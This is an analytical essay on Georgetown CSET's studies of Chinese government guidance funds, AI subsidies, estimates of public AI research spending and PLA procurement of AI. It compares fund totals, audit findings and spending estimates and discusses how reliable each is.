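# CSET's research on Chinese guidance funds, AI subsidies and military AI procurement

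## What CSET studied and what the data can show

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research organization at Georgetown University that opened in January 2019. Some of its researchers study how China pursues its national goals for artificial intelligence, using Chinese-language policy documents, audits, press reports and military purchasing notices. They have looked at three channels through which Chinese state money reaches AI: public-private investment funds known as government guidance funds, subsidies to firms, and purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. All three bear on who carries out Beijing's goals for AI and whether those actors work together.

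Whether investment funds follow a single plan or their sponsors copied each other changes how one reads almost any figure about Chinese AI, even if the funds' totals on paper are the same.

### The 2017 plan

The main statement of the goals is *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), from the State Council, China's cabinet. The council told every provincial-level government, every ministry and the institutions under its direct control to implement the plan carefully.

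DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out the plan's three steps. By 2020, Chinese AI was to match that of the most advanced countries. By 2025, some Chinese technologies were to lead the world, and by 2030 China was to be the world's primary center of AI innovation. The targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion RMB by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

The State Council's plan leaves companies to choose the technical route and develop the products, while government plans, supports and regulates. Under this principle, which it calls “market-dominant”, the market is supposed to allocate resources, with public money as a guide. The plan recommends start-up investment funds to attract “social capital”, meaning money from investors other than the government sponsor, and promises tax relief to small AI firms. It also calls for regular contact between universities,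 companies and arms makers so that civilian AI moves quickly into defense. This is part of military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian firms, universities and technology to modernize its military. CSET's overview of its research on Chinese AI finance treats subsidies and guidance funds as two of the ways the government pursues these ambitions at home.

The plan is fairly exact about who coordinates at the center. A leading small group (a high-level, cross-ministry committee) is in charge overall, and an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology does the daily work. Much of the division of labor came later. The State Council told officials to break the tasks down, name the responsible units and draw up annual schedules. It also wanted trials in departments and localities so that others could copy what worked.

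Ministries followed with their own plans. The industry ministry issued a three-year action plan in December 2017 with nearer-term targets and some concrete metrics for 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. The education ministry wrote a plan for universities expressly to implement the State Council's notice and sent it to every province's education department. CSET translated it as the *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. Many cities, counties and districts also run their own investment funds or incentive schemes.

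In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out that China's technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set targets. So a rise in AI activity after 2017 is not by itself evidence that the government's plan caused it.

### Two readings of Chinese AI policy

On one reading, China is running a "state-directed campaign" in AI. The phrase comes from *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a joint report by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American nonprofit concerned with competition in technology. As evidence of central direction, the report cites Beijing's goal of 105 exaFLOPS of computing power for AI by 2025 (an exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second) and the "East Data, West Compute" policy, which set the regions that should host national data center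 hubs. Strider identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centers and found that 184 of them had a combined capacity, running or announced, of more than 750 exaFLOPS. The report also points to military links. Of 856 organizations with a stake in the buildout, at least 88 had documented ties to the PLA, the defense industry or entities under U.S. sanctions.

On the other reading, local governments and firms lead, and the central state is heavily involved in some areas and only lightly in others. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German think tank MERICS, supplies much of the evidence. It covers events up to spring 2025 and examines each layer of the technology. State support is heaviest for chips, where a national fund announced a third round of 340 billion RMB in 2024 and many provinces and cities also invest. Software frameworks, the toolkits developers use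 to build models, come largely from big companies such as Baidu and Huawei. Developers of language models get a favorable environment but much less direct support. MERICS calls DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models drew worldwide attention, a surprise disruptor, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing planned its rise.

The two readings have more in common than their language suggests. MERICS also reports that Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilization for AI self-reliance in April 2025, and Strider and SCSP describe a good deal of local discretion. They note that a 2023 directive called for “rigid implementation” of the hub layout and for 60 percent of new computing capacity to be built in the hubs. They infer from its tone that earlier construction may not have followed the central design. Both reports discuss the vouchers local governments use to help firms pay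 for computing power. Strider and SCSP treat these as part of a multi-pronged national strategy, while MERICS treats them as incentives for an ecosystem.

Even the overshoot in data centers is ambiguous. Either a well-run campaign or many cities announcing data centers without regard to one another could have beaten the target sevenfold, and 101 of the 207 centers were still only announcements. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence about who decided on each project and whether they took account of what others were doing. CSET's studies come closer to providing that evidence than national totals do, though CSET did most of the work for other purposes.

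### How CSET works

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it describes its job as informing high-stakes decisions about the security implications of new technologies, and its intended audience is mainly American decision-makers. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, its research agenda comes partly from policymakers' questions and partly from gaps its staff notice. It is nonpartisan and does not lobby, though its authors may assess which actions would serve security interests. Philanthropy funds it, and Open Philanthropy is the largest donor. A grant agreement that CSET announced shortly before its third year brought total funding above $100 million. Microsoft, Nvidia, Scale AI and the defense contractor Leidos have given smaller sums.

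This affects which questions CSET asks, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. In its studies of military suppliers, CSET looks closely at which ones U.S. sanctions and export controls already cover. The studies were not designed to find out whether two PLA units bought the same software from different firms, which would be less useful for an export-control official to know.

*CSET Analyses of China's Technology Policies and Ecosystem* (Daniels, 2023) describes CSET's method in three parts. Translators had produced more than 500 original English versions of Chinese policy documents by 2023. Data scientists build collections too large to read by hand. In one project, they trained a language-processing model to find Chinese AI companies that two leading commercial databases had missed. Specialists in fields such as chips, cybersecurity and patents then interpret the results.

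CSET also grades written sources by how authoritative they are. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) calls a source authoritative if it reflects the official position, as the finance ministry, the National Audit Office and the party newspaper *People's Daily* do. State-supervised newspapers and academic journals are quasi-authoritative, and private consultancies, independent media and market researchers are non-authoritative. The grade measures how well a source represents what the authorities want, so an authoritative source may still be incomplete, sanitized or wrong about the facts. Some of the best data come from non-authoritative sources, including the paper's nationwide count of guidance funds, which the private research firm Zero2IPO compiled.

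Critical audits are perhaps the most useful documents in the set. The National Audit Office's criticism of local funds carries official authority, and the office has little reason to flatter them, though it may have its own reasons for choosing which funds to inspect. Luong and colleagues also warn that provincial officials sometimes interpret central guidelines and implement “their own version”, so a central document is poor evidence of what a province did.

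The fund study is qualitative. CSET researchers read hundreds of documents and picked excerpts they considered representative, but did not count how many documents supported each point. The study can show that a problem existed and that informed people in China complained about it. It shows how common the problem was only where an audit or a market survey gives a number.

CSET’s data on military purchases come from public notices, mainly of two kinds. In a request for proposals, a military buyer describes what it wants, which shows demand. An award notice names the winner of a contract, which shows supply. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) drew that distinction and relied mainly on awards. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used only awards, to identify the PLA’s suppliers. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco,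 Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) used requests from the same two years.

| Study | Published | Material | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues | March 2021 | Policies, audits, press, interviews and market research on guidance funds | Mostly November 2014 to November 2020 | Hundreds of documents |
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | October 2021 | Procurement records of the PLA and state-owned defense companies | March 30 to December 1, 2020 | 343 AI-related contracts, from 66,207 records |
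| McFaul and colleagues | September 2025 | AI-related award notices of the PLA | January 2023 to December 2024 | 2,857 notices |
| Probasco and colleagues | February 2026 | AI-related requests for proposals of the PLA | January 2023 to December 2024 | More than 9,000 requests |

The figures in the last column are mostly not comparable. The increase from 343 contracts to 2,857 does not show that military AI buying rose eightfold, because the first sample covers eight months and the second covers two years (with a batch missing from January to April 2023). The 2021 study also counts state-owned arms companies among the buyers, and the two teams identified AI contracts by different methods. The gap between 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards is not a failure rate, because neither team traced requests through to awards.

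Secrecy limits all three procurement studies. About a quarter of the 66,207 records from 2020 were marked confidential or secret, and both later datasets exclude classified documents. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot claim that their notices represent all of the PLA's AI purchasing. The studies also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. CSET posted the raw contract data for *Harnessed Lightning* on GitHub. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and its authors omitted citations to individual documents because the documents are sensitive, so readers must either trust the quotations or contact the authors.

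### Coordinated, decentralized and duplicative execution

Execution is coordinated when the bodies involved divide the work, share results or follow a common allocation of tasks. Coordinated investment funds would specialize. A province with a strong drug industry would back biotech, its neighbor would back something else, and national funds would take the projects too large for either. In military purchasing, one unit would buy a common tool for several, or ask for an addition to another unit's system. The absence of such patterns in public notices is only weak evidence against coordination, because a common scheme could be in classified documents. The open requests are also mostly for small sums, and Probasco and colleagues think the PLA published them largely to reach vendors it had not worked with before. Units are probably most likely to act alone on purchases like these, so the public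 record may make the PLA look less coordinated than it is.

Decentralized execution means many local or lower-level bodies decide for themselves how to pursue a central goal. It should produce many separate sponsors or buyers, and terms that vary from place to place. The computing vouchers that Strider and SCSP describe fit this pattern well. Shanghai covers 20 percent of contracting costs for firms working on core algorithms and models, and Hangzhou set aside 50 million RMB a year for small and medium-sized firms to buy computing power.

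Execution is duplicative when several bodies fund or buy much the same thing without dividing the work. Signs of this include near-identical fund mandates in the same area, or several units asking for the same system within a few months. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm that found nearly ten guidance funds for "strategic emerging industries" in one city in central China. Duplication is harder to establish in military purchasing. Fedasiuk and colleagues warn that award notices contain very little about a product's technical specifications. Two contracts for an "intelligent" platform may therefore be for very different products. Requests for proposals are more detailed, but Probasco and colleagues chose not to count them by technique or task because many were too vague to classify and others fell under several headings.

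"Decentralized" describes who makes the decisions, and separate decisions can still be coordinated. Cities may each choose their own AI projects and then share what they learn, as the State Council intended when it called for local trials and the spread of repeatable methods. A provincial fund can put up part of the money for a joint fund with the province's cities and counties and let them choose the projects.

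Central direction can produce duplication. In 2010, the central government named seven strategic industries. A government researcher quoted by Luong and colleagues said it never expected each province to invest in all seven at once, but local governments saw each industry they added as a way to claim more central funding. The provinces made these choices themselves, in response to a central incentive, so someone looking only at the resulting funds could take them for either a coordinated national campaign or uncoordinated local investment.

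Whether overlap is bad depends on what is being copied. If nobody knows which AI chip design will work, funding three teams to try different designs reduces the risk of backing only the wrong one, and rivalry may make them all work faster. This argument is much weaker for a known product with a limited market. One Chinese financial official, speaking anonymously in 2016, warned that if every province invested in the same favored industries, there would be excess capacity within three years. To tell the two cases apart, one would want to know whether the projects differ in approach, whether funders drop the ones that fail, and whether anyone else learns from the failures. Lists of funds or contracts seldom include this information. Rival bids for a single contract show competition among suppliers, but two buyers may still be paying separately for the same thing.

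## Government guidance funds

Government guidance funds are meant both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy. They are supposed to take an ownership share in the firms they finance, unlike a subsidy, which is a payment the firm keeps. Central agencies and a few local governments set up the first funds in the early to mid-2000s, and most of today's funds date from a boom between 2015 and 2018.

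### How the money moves

According to Luong and colleagues, a government agency usually creates the fund, sets a fundraising target and contributes part of the money from its budget, typically 20 to 30 percent of the target. Other investors are supposed to supply the rest, known as "social capital". Most funds are limited partnerships, in which these investors share the gains and losses but leave investment decisions to a general partner. The general partner may be an office the government created, a state-owned investment company or a professional fund manager. To attract investors, the agency may give up interest on its own money or agree to cover the other investors' losses.

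The manager then either invests in companies directly or puts money into sub-funds that choose the companies. Sub-funds bring in more money from other investors for each yuan of public money. If a city supplies 20 percent of a parent fund, and the parent supplies 25 percent of a sub-fund, the city's budget accounts for only 5 percent of the money in the sub-fund.

Local governments usually want this money spent in their own area. Lin and Tang (2026), in *政府投资基金* ("government investment funds"), report that a sub-fund must typically invest between 0.5 and 2 times the local government's contribution in that government's area. At a multiple of two, a sub-fund of 1 billion RMB that took 250 million from a city must invest half its capital there. Strict versions of the rule count only companies registered locally, while looser ones also count a company from elsewhere that opens a subsidiary, pays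 taxes or creates jobs in the area. Many funds ask the companies they back to relocate to the area or build a factory there.

State-owned companies and banks can also supply "social capital". The first phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the national chip fund, raised much of its money this way. The Ministry of Finance held 25.95 percent, well within the usual range for a sponsor. China Development Bank Capital held 23.07 percent, China National Tobacco Corporation 14.42 percent, and Beijing E-Town and China Mobile 7.21 percent each. The ministry attracted almost three yuan from other parts of the state for each one it put in. According to a 2018 press article that Luong and colleagues quote, no private capital took part.

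State investors have a reason to prefer guidance funds, according to a former senior official: they take the blame if they lose money with an ordinary fund manager, but if they lose it in a guidance fund, they can say they were following government policy.

### What CSET found in 2021

In early 2020 China had 1,741 guidance funds, which together aimed to raise 11 trillion RMB and had raised 4.76 trillion. National funds were few but typically several times larger than local ones. Cities and districts had nearly 1,300 funds by mid-2019, so most funds had a sponsor with a fairly small territory to invest in.

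A 2016 audit by the National Audit Office covered 235 guidance funds in 16 provinces. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) reports that private capital made up 15 percent of the money these funds raised. CSET's study translates the finding as "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which reads as though some 200 funds had found no outside investors. The first version is probably right, since "funds in place" is a common translation of a Chinese term for money already paid in. Fifteen percent is still very low for funds that aim for 70 to 80 percent, and the truly private share was even lower if the auditors' "social capital" included state-owned companies.

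Funds that did raise money often struggled to spend it. In a 2018 spot check of provincial venture capital guidance funds, the audit office found that one in six had never made an outside investment. When guidance funds did invest, they tended to choose established companies. A state financial news outlet reported in 2018 that about a quarter of their investments went to seed or start-up stage companies and nearly three-quarters to expanding or mature ones. Officials who are responsible for state assets dislike losses, and the rules define "startup" so broadly that a fairly mature company can qualify.

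Many of the managers were also officials or their appointees. Government departments had directly appointed 122 of the management companies for the 235 funds in the 2016 audit. Local auditors found that funds in Shandong had put nearly 2 billion RMB into uses such as entrusted loans and asset management products. In Dalian, they found that 11 of a sub-fund's 15 projects fell short of expectations, and 8 of those were in court when the fund tried to withdraw.

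### Why the funds overlap

Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm that saw many regions open AI funds "even though there are few local companies in the AI field". A fund in such a region must invest in AI, and its sponsor wants the money spent locally, so it has few companies to choose from. Either the money sits idle or the manager stretches the rules, and the research firm reported that some managers backed projects that barely qualified. The duplication of AI funds across regions therefore probably explains some of the idle money that CSET documented.

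Local governments opened these funds partly because they expected more central money for each central priority they adopted, as the government researcher quoted earlier said of the seven strategic industries. Lin and Tang add two more reasons. The first is that in 2014 the State Council restricted the tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land that local governments had used to compete for companies, so they competed with funds instead. In 2016 alone, governments set up more than 400 funds, nearly four-fifths of them at the level of prefectural cities or below. The second is that an official who invests in a sector Beijing favors runs little political risk even if the investment fails, while one who picks a sector Beijing has not endorsed must answer for that choice.

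Lin and Tang compared the priority sectors of the largest fund in each province. Nearly every province prioritized advanced equipment, electric and smart vehicles, environmental technology, new materials, biotech and big data, though only a few had the industrial base for them. Lin and Tang counted AI separately but do not describe it as nearly universal. Copying may therefore have been less widespread in AI than in biotech or cars, although "big data" probably covers some AI projects. The comparison covers stated priorities, while the funds' actual investments were spread over many industries, and real estate was among the largest by value.

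Provinces with weaker industry and tighter budgets set up the most funds relative to the size of their economies. This fits the idea that funds replaced tax breaks and cheap land, because these provinces had relied heavily on such methods. But a correlation across provinces can't show why any one government opened a fund.

The overlap was thus at least partly a response to the central government, which gave every province the same list of favored industries. But central leaders have tended to blame the provinces. At the annual economic work conference in 2025, Xi Jinping complained that some places start making chips when they see others doing so.

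### The case for guidance funds

CSET judged the guidance fund model very likely better than the alternatives the government would otherwise use, such as direct state ownership or cash handouts to favored companies, and did not conclude that the model had failed.

The case for guidance funds rests partly on long-term investment and partly on professional management. The manager of a Beijing science and technology fund with a 15-year term said that a young technology company needs at least five or six years before an investor can see how it has turned out, and many Chinese investors want their money back sooner. Under a subsidy program, officials decide who gets the money and may have little reason to care whether the firm succeeds. A professional manager whose pay and reputation depend on returns has more reason to care, and usually knows more companies. Luong and colleagues also found funds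 that had ended bad partnerships and dropped unrealistic goals.

Shengrui, one of the study's success stories, is a company in the city of Weifang that had developed an eight-speed automatic transmission but lacked the money to mass-produce it. The city built a fund around the project, and the fund supplied 13.2 million RMB in equity and 100 million RMB in debt. The city's finance director presented this as a model for others, and it may well have been useful. But nearly nine-tenths of the money was debt, so the deal looks more like a development loan than patient investment.

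CSET based its judgment on the logic of the model and on the views of officials and investors, some of whom run guidance funds. It did not compare companies that received fund money with similar companies that received subsidies. Later research partly supports its judgment. Lin and Tang review studies that found more innovation in core technologies and higher productivity among companies the funds backed. Other studies in their review found that returns were low and that private fund managers avoided government partners to escape interference. Much of this research uses data on listed companies, but more than 99.5 percent of the funds' investments go to unlisted ones, so these studies mostly cover the more successful companies.

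### How good the numbers are

The evidence of failure has its own biases. Many of CSET's excerpts come from the press, which is less likely to cover funds that work quietly, and auditors look for faults. The one-in-six figure comes from a spot check, so it may not hold for all provincial venture funds, let alone for city funds or the big national ones.

CSET's totals depend heavily on the database of one company, Zero2IPO. Wei and colleagues use the same database, so their study cannot independently confirm the totals. They found that by 2021 only 26 percent of funds had met their fundraising targets and only about a third had made at least one investment. These figures are not directly comparable with the audit office's much more favorable result from 2018, because the auditors looked only at provincial venture capital funds, while Wei and colleagues counted recorded investments by funds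 of every kind. Their five interviews in Beijing provide evidence that does not depend on the database. An executive at a leading venture capital firm told them that the best firms can raise money elsewhere and have little need for government funds. Weaker firms are more willing to accept the terms, but they have trouble attracting the private money the government wants.

Other compilers have since published figures, which differ a great deal. Some appear in Yang (2025), *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, a Chinese newspaper report on new fund rules.

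| Date | Funds | Target (trillion RMB) | Money in the funds (trillion RMB) | Compiler | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised | Zero2IPO | Luong and colleagues |
| End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 | not given | Zero2IPO | Wei and colleagues |
| 2022 | 2,107 | 12.84 | 6.51 raised | Zero2IPO | CSET |
| 2023 | not given | 12.19 | not given | Zero2IPO | Yang |
| Mid-2024 | over 2,000 | not given | about 4.5 managed | not named | Yang |
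| End of 2024 | over 2,000 | not given | over 8 subscribed | not named | Lin and Tang |
| End of 2024 | 1,627 | not given | about 3.35 | CVSource | Lin and Tang |

Even Zero2IPO's figures are hard to compare with one another. The combined target fell between early 2020 and the end of 2021 while the number of funds rose, perhaps because the two studies counted different sets of funds. For the end of 2024, one total is more than twice the other. This may be partly because subscribed money is what investors have promised, and they often pay it over several years.

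### The rules and funds of 2025 and 2026

The State Council (2025) responded to many of the complaints in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds*. It told governments not to set up funds to attract companies to their area, and encouraged them to reduce or abolish local investment quotas. It also told evaluators to tolerate normal investment losses and not to judge a fund by a single project or year. Counties need approval from a higher level of government to open a fund.

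The State Council says that the same government should not, in principle, set up two funds for the same industry. This rule would apply to the city that had nearly ten funds for strategic emerging industries, but it would not prevent two neighboring cities from each having an AI fund. Preventing duplication between cities is the responsibility of provincial governments, which must coordinate the funds in their regions, and of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency.

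The NDRC and three other departments added detailed rules in January 2026. Under the NDRC's *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), each province draws up a list of priority sectors for its funds and files it with the commission. Before opening a fund, a government department must ask the planning office at its own level whether the sector fits. Similar funds in one area that clearly overlap are to adjust and then close when their terms end, and the NDRC encourages mergers.

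One agency should now have every province's list for the first time. But provinces only file the lists, and the rules don't explicitly let the commission reject a list because a neighboring province has chosen the same sectors. The rules also tell funds to choose from industries listed as encouraged in national catalogues. The catalogues are the same nationwide, which is how much of the copying began.

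More rules followed in June 2026. *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段*, Zhang and Zhang's analysis for the rating agency Dagong, reports that counties may in principle no longer open such funds and that provinces must merge overlapping ones in stages.

Meanwhile, Beijing opened large funds of its own. In April 2025, Ma and Tan reported in *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* that the industry and finance ministries had jointly established a national AI fund. It has 60.06 billion RMB and a 13-year term, and is meant to back young companies in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. According to TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support*, its only limited partner is the third phase of the national chip fund, which put in 60 billion RMB. The third phase has 19 state shareholders. Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry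 of Finance has the biggest stake, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. The AI fund therefore repeats the ownership pattern of the first chip fund, except that the state shareholders invest through the chip fund's third phase.

A much larger venture capital guidance fund began work in December 2025. *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) describes a three-tier structure in which 100 billion RMB of government money is supposed to grow to 1 trillion through regional funds and sub-funds. The fund has a 20-year term, with ten years to invest and ten to sell. Its three regional funds cover the Beijing area, the Shanghai area and the Pearl River Delta. This design is more coordinated than the one CSET studied, because a fund that spans several provinces or cities has less reason than a city fund to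 insist that companies build a local factory. It also favors places that already have the most technology companies.

### CSET's indicators since 2020

In 2021 CSET listed 19 signs that would show whether guidance funds were getting better or worse. Fundraising has improved. The funds had raised 43 percent of their combined target in early 2020 and 51 percent by the count reported in 2023, and the average fund had raised about 3.1 billion RMB, up from 2.7 billion. But the shortfall barely changed, from 6.24 trillion RMB to 6.33 trillion, because targets kept rising. The totals for 2024 and later are too inconsistent to extend these comparisons.

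CSET also hoped to see more investors with no ties to the state, but the situation has probably worsened. State money made up 88.8 percent of institutional commitments to Chinese private equity funds in 2024, according to an industry report cited by the Chinese trade news site Laoyaoba. The state share rose again in the first eleven months of 2025, according to *湖南省私募股权市场发展报告* (2025), a market study by the fund data company Zerone. These figures cover the whole private equity market rather than guidance funds alone, but they show how little non-state money is available. Non-state institutions committed roughly 140 billion RMB in 2024, while the new venture capital fund is meant to raise 900 billion RMB from outside the central budget. Spread over ten years, that would take more than three-fifths of all non-state commitments at the 2024 rate, so much of the fund's "social capital" will almost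 certainly come from the state again.

Local investment quotas have loosened. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required half their money to be invested locally, down from the usual 70 percent a few years earlier. Lin and Tang report that the typical multiple has since fallen from about two to about one. Even so, through 2023 a high share of the money from provincial and local funds went to companies in the home province.

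There are some signs that investment is shifting to earlier-stage companies. Start-up-stage companies accounted for 49 percent of Chinese private equity deals in 2024, up six percentage points from the year before, though seed-stage deals fell sharply. These figures again cover the whole market, so they are only loosely comparable with CSET's figures for guidance funds.

CSET wanted a standard system for judging fund management, and the NDRC issued national evaluation rules with its January 2026 measures. Evaluation results will affect a fund's budget, whether it continues and how its managers are assessed (Zhu 2026, *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*). It is still unclear whether governments will close weak funds. Mergers and closures under the new rules would be better evidence of less duplication than the rules themselves.

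Exits, the sales through which a fund gets its money back, have improved little. CSET treated continued reliance on stock market listings as a sign of failure. In Lin and Tang's data, listings account for nearly 40 percent of exits, or about half counting shares sold after a listing. Regulators have allowed fewer listings since 2023, and managers hesitate to sell at a loss because auditors may hold them responsible. In March 2026 the NDRC's director said the government would set up a national merger and acquisition fund to make exits easier, according to MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026). The new fund will have to work quickly, because many guidance funds from the boom years reach the end of their terms between 2024 and 2028.

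## Subsidies and estimates of state spending on AI

Unlike guidance funds, subsidies are not expected to earn a financial return, so their results depend heavily on how officials choose the recipients.

### How subsidies select firms

One way to award subsidies is through a contest. In 2018 the company iDeepWise won a competition run by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a platform for cooperation between government and business. CSET reports that the company received 500,000 RMB in cash and 20 million RMB in research subsidies over three years. In 2019 iDeepWise became the first AI company to get money from Huawei's venture capital arm. CSET thinks such prizes, though small, can help a young company raise its profile and find other investors. But a company good enough to win the contest might have attracted Huawei's investment anyway.

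The "Little Giants" program is much larger. The industry ministry started it in 2018 to support small and medium-sized companies in strategic sectors such as manufacturing, hardware and software. CSET researcher Luong (2024) reported in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that 12,756 companies had been named Little Giants by July 2023. The finance and industry ministries promised companies in the first three of the five batches more than 10 billion RMB in grants and subsidies between 2021 and 2025. It is unclear whether every company received money, and the subsidies cover far more than AI.

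The Little Giant title may be worth more to companies than the grant. Little Giants have raised 1,597 billion RMB in venture capital since 2018, roughly 160 times the promised grants. Luong attributes their popularity with investors to the government's interest in them, though the ministry presumably also picked companies that would have attracted investors anyway.

The central government runs the Little Giants program, so one ministry can at least identify all the recipients. The iDeepWise case is less clear because CSET's overview doesn't identify which level of government paid the research subsidy. Luong told the commission that subsidies and guidance funds both suffer from waste and a lack of coordination, but her example came from CSET's study of guidance funds. CSET has much less evidence about how well subsidies are coordinated.

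### Public research spending in 2018

In 2018 an American general, VeraLinn Jamieson, estimated that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Commentators often repeated these figures as if they covered only public spending on research, though she had not said so. The CSET paper *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) tested whether public research spending could be anywhere near that high.

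China's budget has no line for AI, so CSET researchers took the finance ministry's totals for different types of research and multiplied each by an assumed AI share. For basic research, they took the share from the National Natural Science Foundation, whose grants are public. A keyword search found that AI projects received 3.1 percent of the grant money. Under the foundation's own categories, the share was 1.2 percent for AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included.

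To estimate AI's share of spending on applied research and development, CSET's researchers read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 projects. They counted 22 as AI projects by a strict standard and 85 by a generous one. The calls gave no budgets for single projects, so the researchers divided each program's money equally among its projects, which put AI's share at 3 to 13 percent. They lowered the upper estimate to 10 percent because many projects in the generous count were for robots or "smart" infrastructure and probably spent heavily on hardware.

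The military figure required more guesswork. The finance ministry's total for science and technology was 308.8 billion RMB higher than the sum of its listed items. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of the difference could be military, that 60 percent of it went to research, and that 1 to 10 percent of this research was on AI.

| Spending in 2018 | Total (billion RMB) | Assumed AI share | AI research (billion RMB) |
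|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military research | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. The arithmetic is correct apart from some rounding and an endnote that drops a zero from the foundation's budget without affecting the result. The least reliable part is the share for applied research, which accounts for most of the total. The 40 calls offered 13.6 billion RMB, less than 4 percent of the spending they are used to represent, and most of them came out in 2019. The low end of the military range is also not a true minimum, because it is 1 percent of a sum that treats the whole unexplained difference as military, which the authors thought highly unlikely.

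They called the findings provisional for these reasons, and asked readers to rely only on the order of magnitude and not to cite the component figures on their own. They had low to moderate confidence that China spent a few billion dollars, and more confidence that it did not spend tens of billions. The second conclusion is much better supported, because AI would have had to receive more than a fifth of all public research money, civilian and military, to reach even $20 billion.

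### A lower count for the competitive programs

Two months later, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the U.S. government, published a much smaller estimate. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found $138 million of civilian AI research in programs that award money competitively: $32 million from the science foundation, $24 million from the key programs and $82 million from a national AI "megaproject." It put CSET's figure for the same programs at $211 million to $452 million. CSET had left megaprojects out of its calculation of AI shares. Without them, IDA's figure is $56 million and CSET's is $80 million to $321 million.

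The two teams disagreed mainly about what counts as AI. IDA followed the U.S. government's budget categories, under which a project counts as AI only if it doesn't fit better under another heading, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. A keyword search of the key programs turned up 61 projects, but only 11, worth 162 million RMB, met this definition. Another 33 projects, worth 610 million RMB, belonged under other headings and may have included some AI work.

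The megaproject's $82 million budget covers the full length of its projects, typically three to five years, rather than 2018 alone. So IDA's $138 million estimate, which it calls a lower bound, may be too high for a single year.

IDA declined to estimate China's wider spending on AI research. The science foundation and the key programs made up only about 10 percent of the roughly $60 billion that Chinese governments spent on civilian research in 2018, and Colvin and colleagues doubted that anyone could analyze the rest in similar detail. Both teams had also chosen programs known to fund AI, which probably makes any extrapolation from them too high. Applying IDA's shares to CSET's civilian totals anyway gives about half a billion dollars, compared with CSET's $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion. IDA's work supports CSET's conclusion that China was not spending tens of billions, but casts doubt on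 "a few billion".

Both teams kept guidance funds separate, since companies can spend an equity investment on anything. CSET's deliberately generous estimate was that the funds invested $2 billion to $8 billion in AI businesses in 2018. IDA calculated that venture investment in Chinese AI companies totaled about $6 billion that year, so the top of CSET's range is probably impossible.

### The $1.6 billion military estimate

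In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. They found that 343 of 18,354 public equipment contracts, or 1.9 percent, were related to AI. Equipment took 41 percent of the military budget in 2017, and the same share of the $209 billion budget for 2021 would be about $86 billion. Multiplying this by 1.9 percent gives $1.6 billion.

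This method treats a share of contracts as a share of money. A $1,300 alarm system counts as much as a $3 million drone data platform, the most expensive AI purchase with a known price. The method works only if AI contracts are as large, on average, as the PLA's other equipment contracts. At the rate in CSET's sample, the PLA would issue about 27,500 public contracts a year. Dividing the $86 billion among them gives an average of $3.1 million, while the AI contracts with known prices averaged $240,000.

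The contract prices suggest a far lower total. The 205 AI contracts that listed a price added up to $49 million. (An endnote gives the sum as 3.5 billion RMB, which must be a slip for about 350 million.) If the other 138 contracts were similar in size and buying continued at the same pace all year, the annual total would be about $120 million, or a thirteenth of CSET's estimate.

That figure is certainly too low for the PLA as a whole, because it leaves out everything secret or unpublished. Fedasiuk and colleagues argue that the most expensive AI projects are probably classified, so $1.6 billion is a minimum. They may be right about the projects, but the equipment budget also pays for ships and aircraft. If AI makes up little of their cost, its share of the budget could be well below 1.9 percent. The estimate also depends on which buyers are counted. State-owned arms companies and research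 institutes awarded most of the contracts in the sample. Among the PLA's five main service branches, about one contract in 20 involved AI, and applying the same method to those branches alone would give $4.3 billion.

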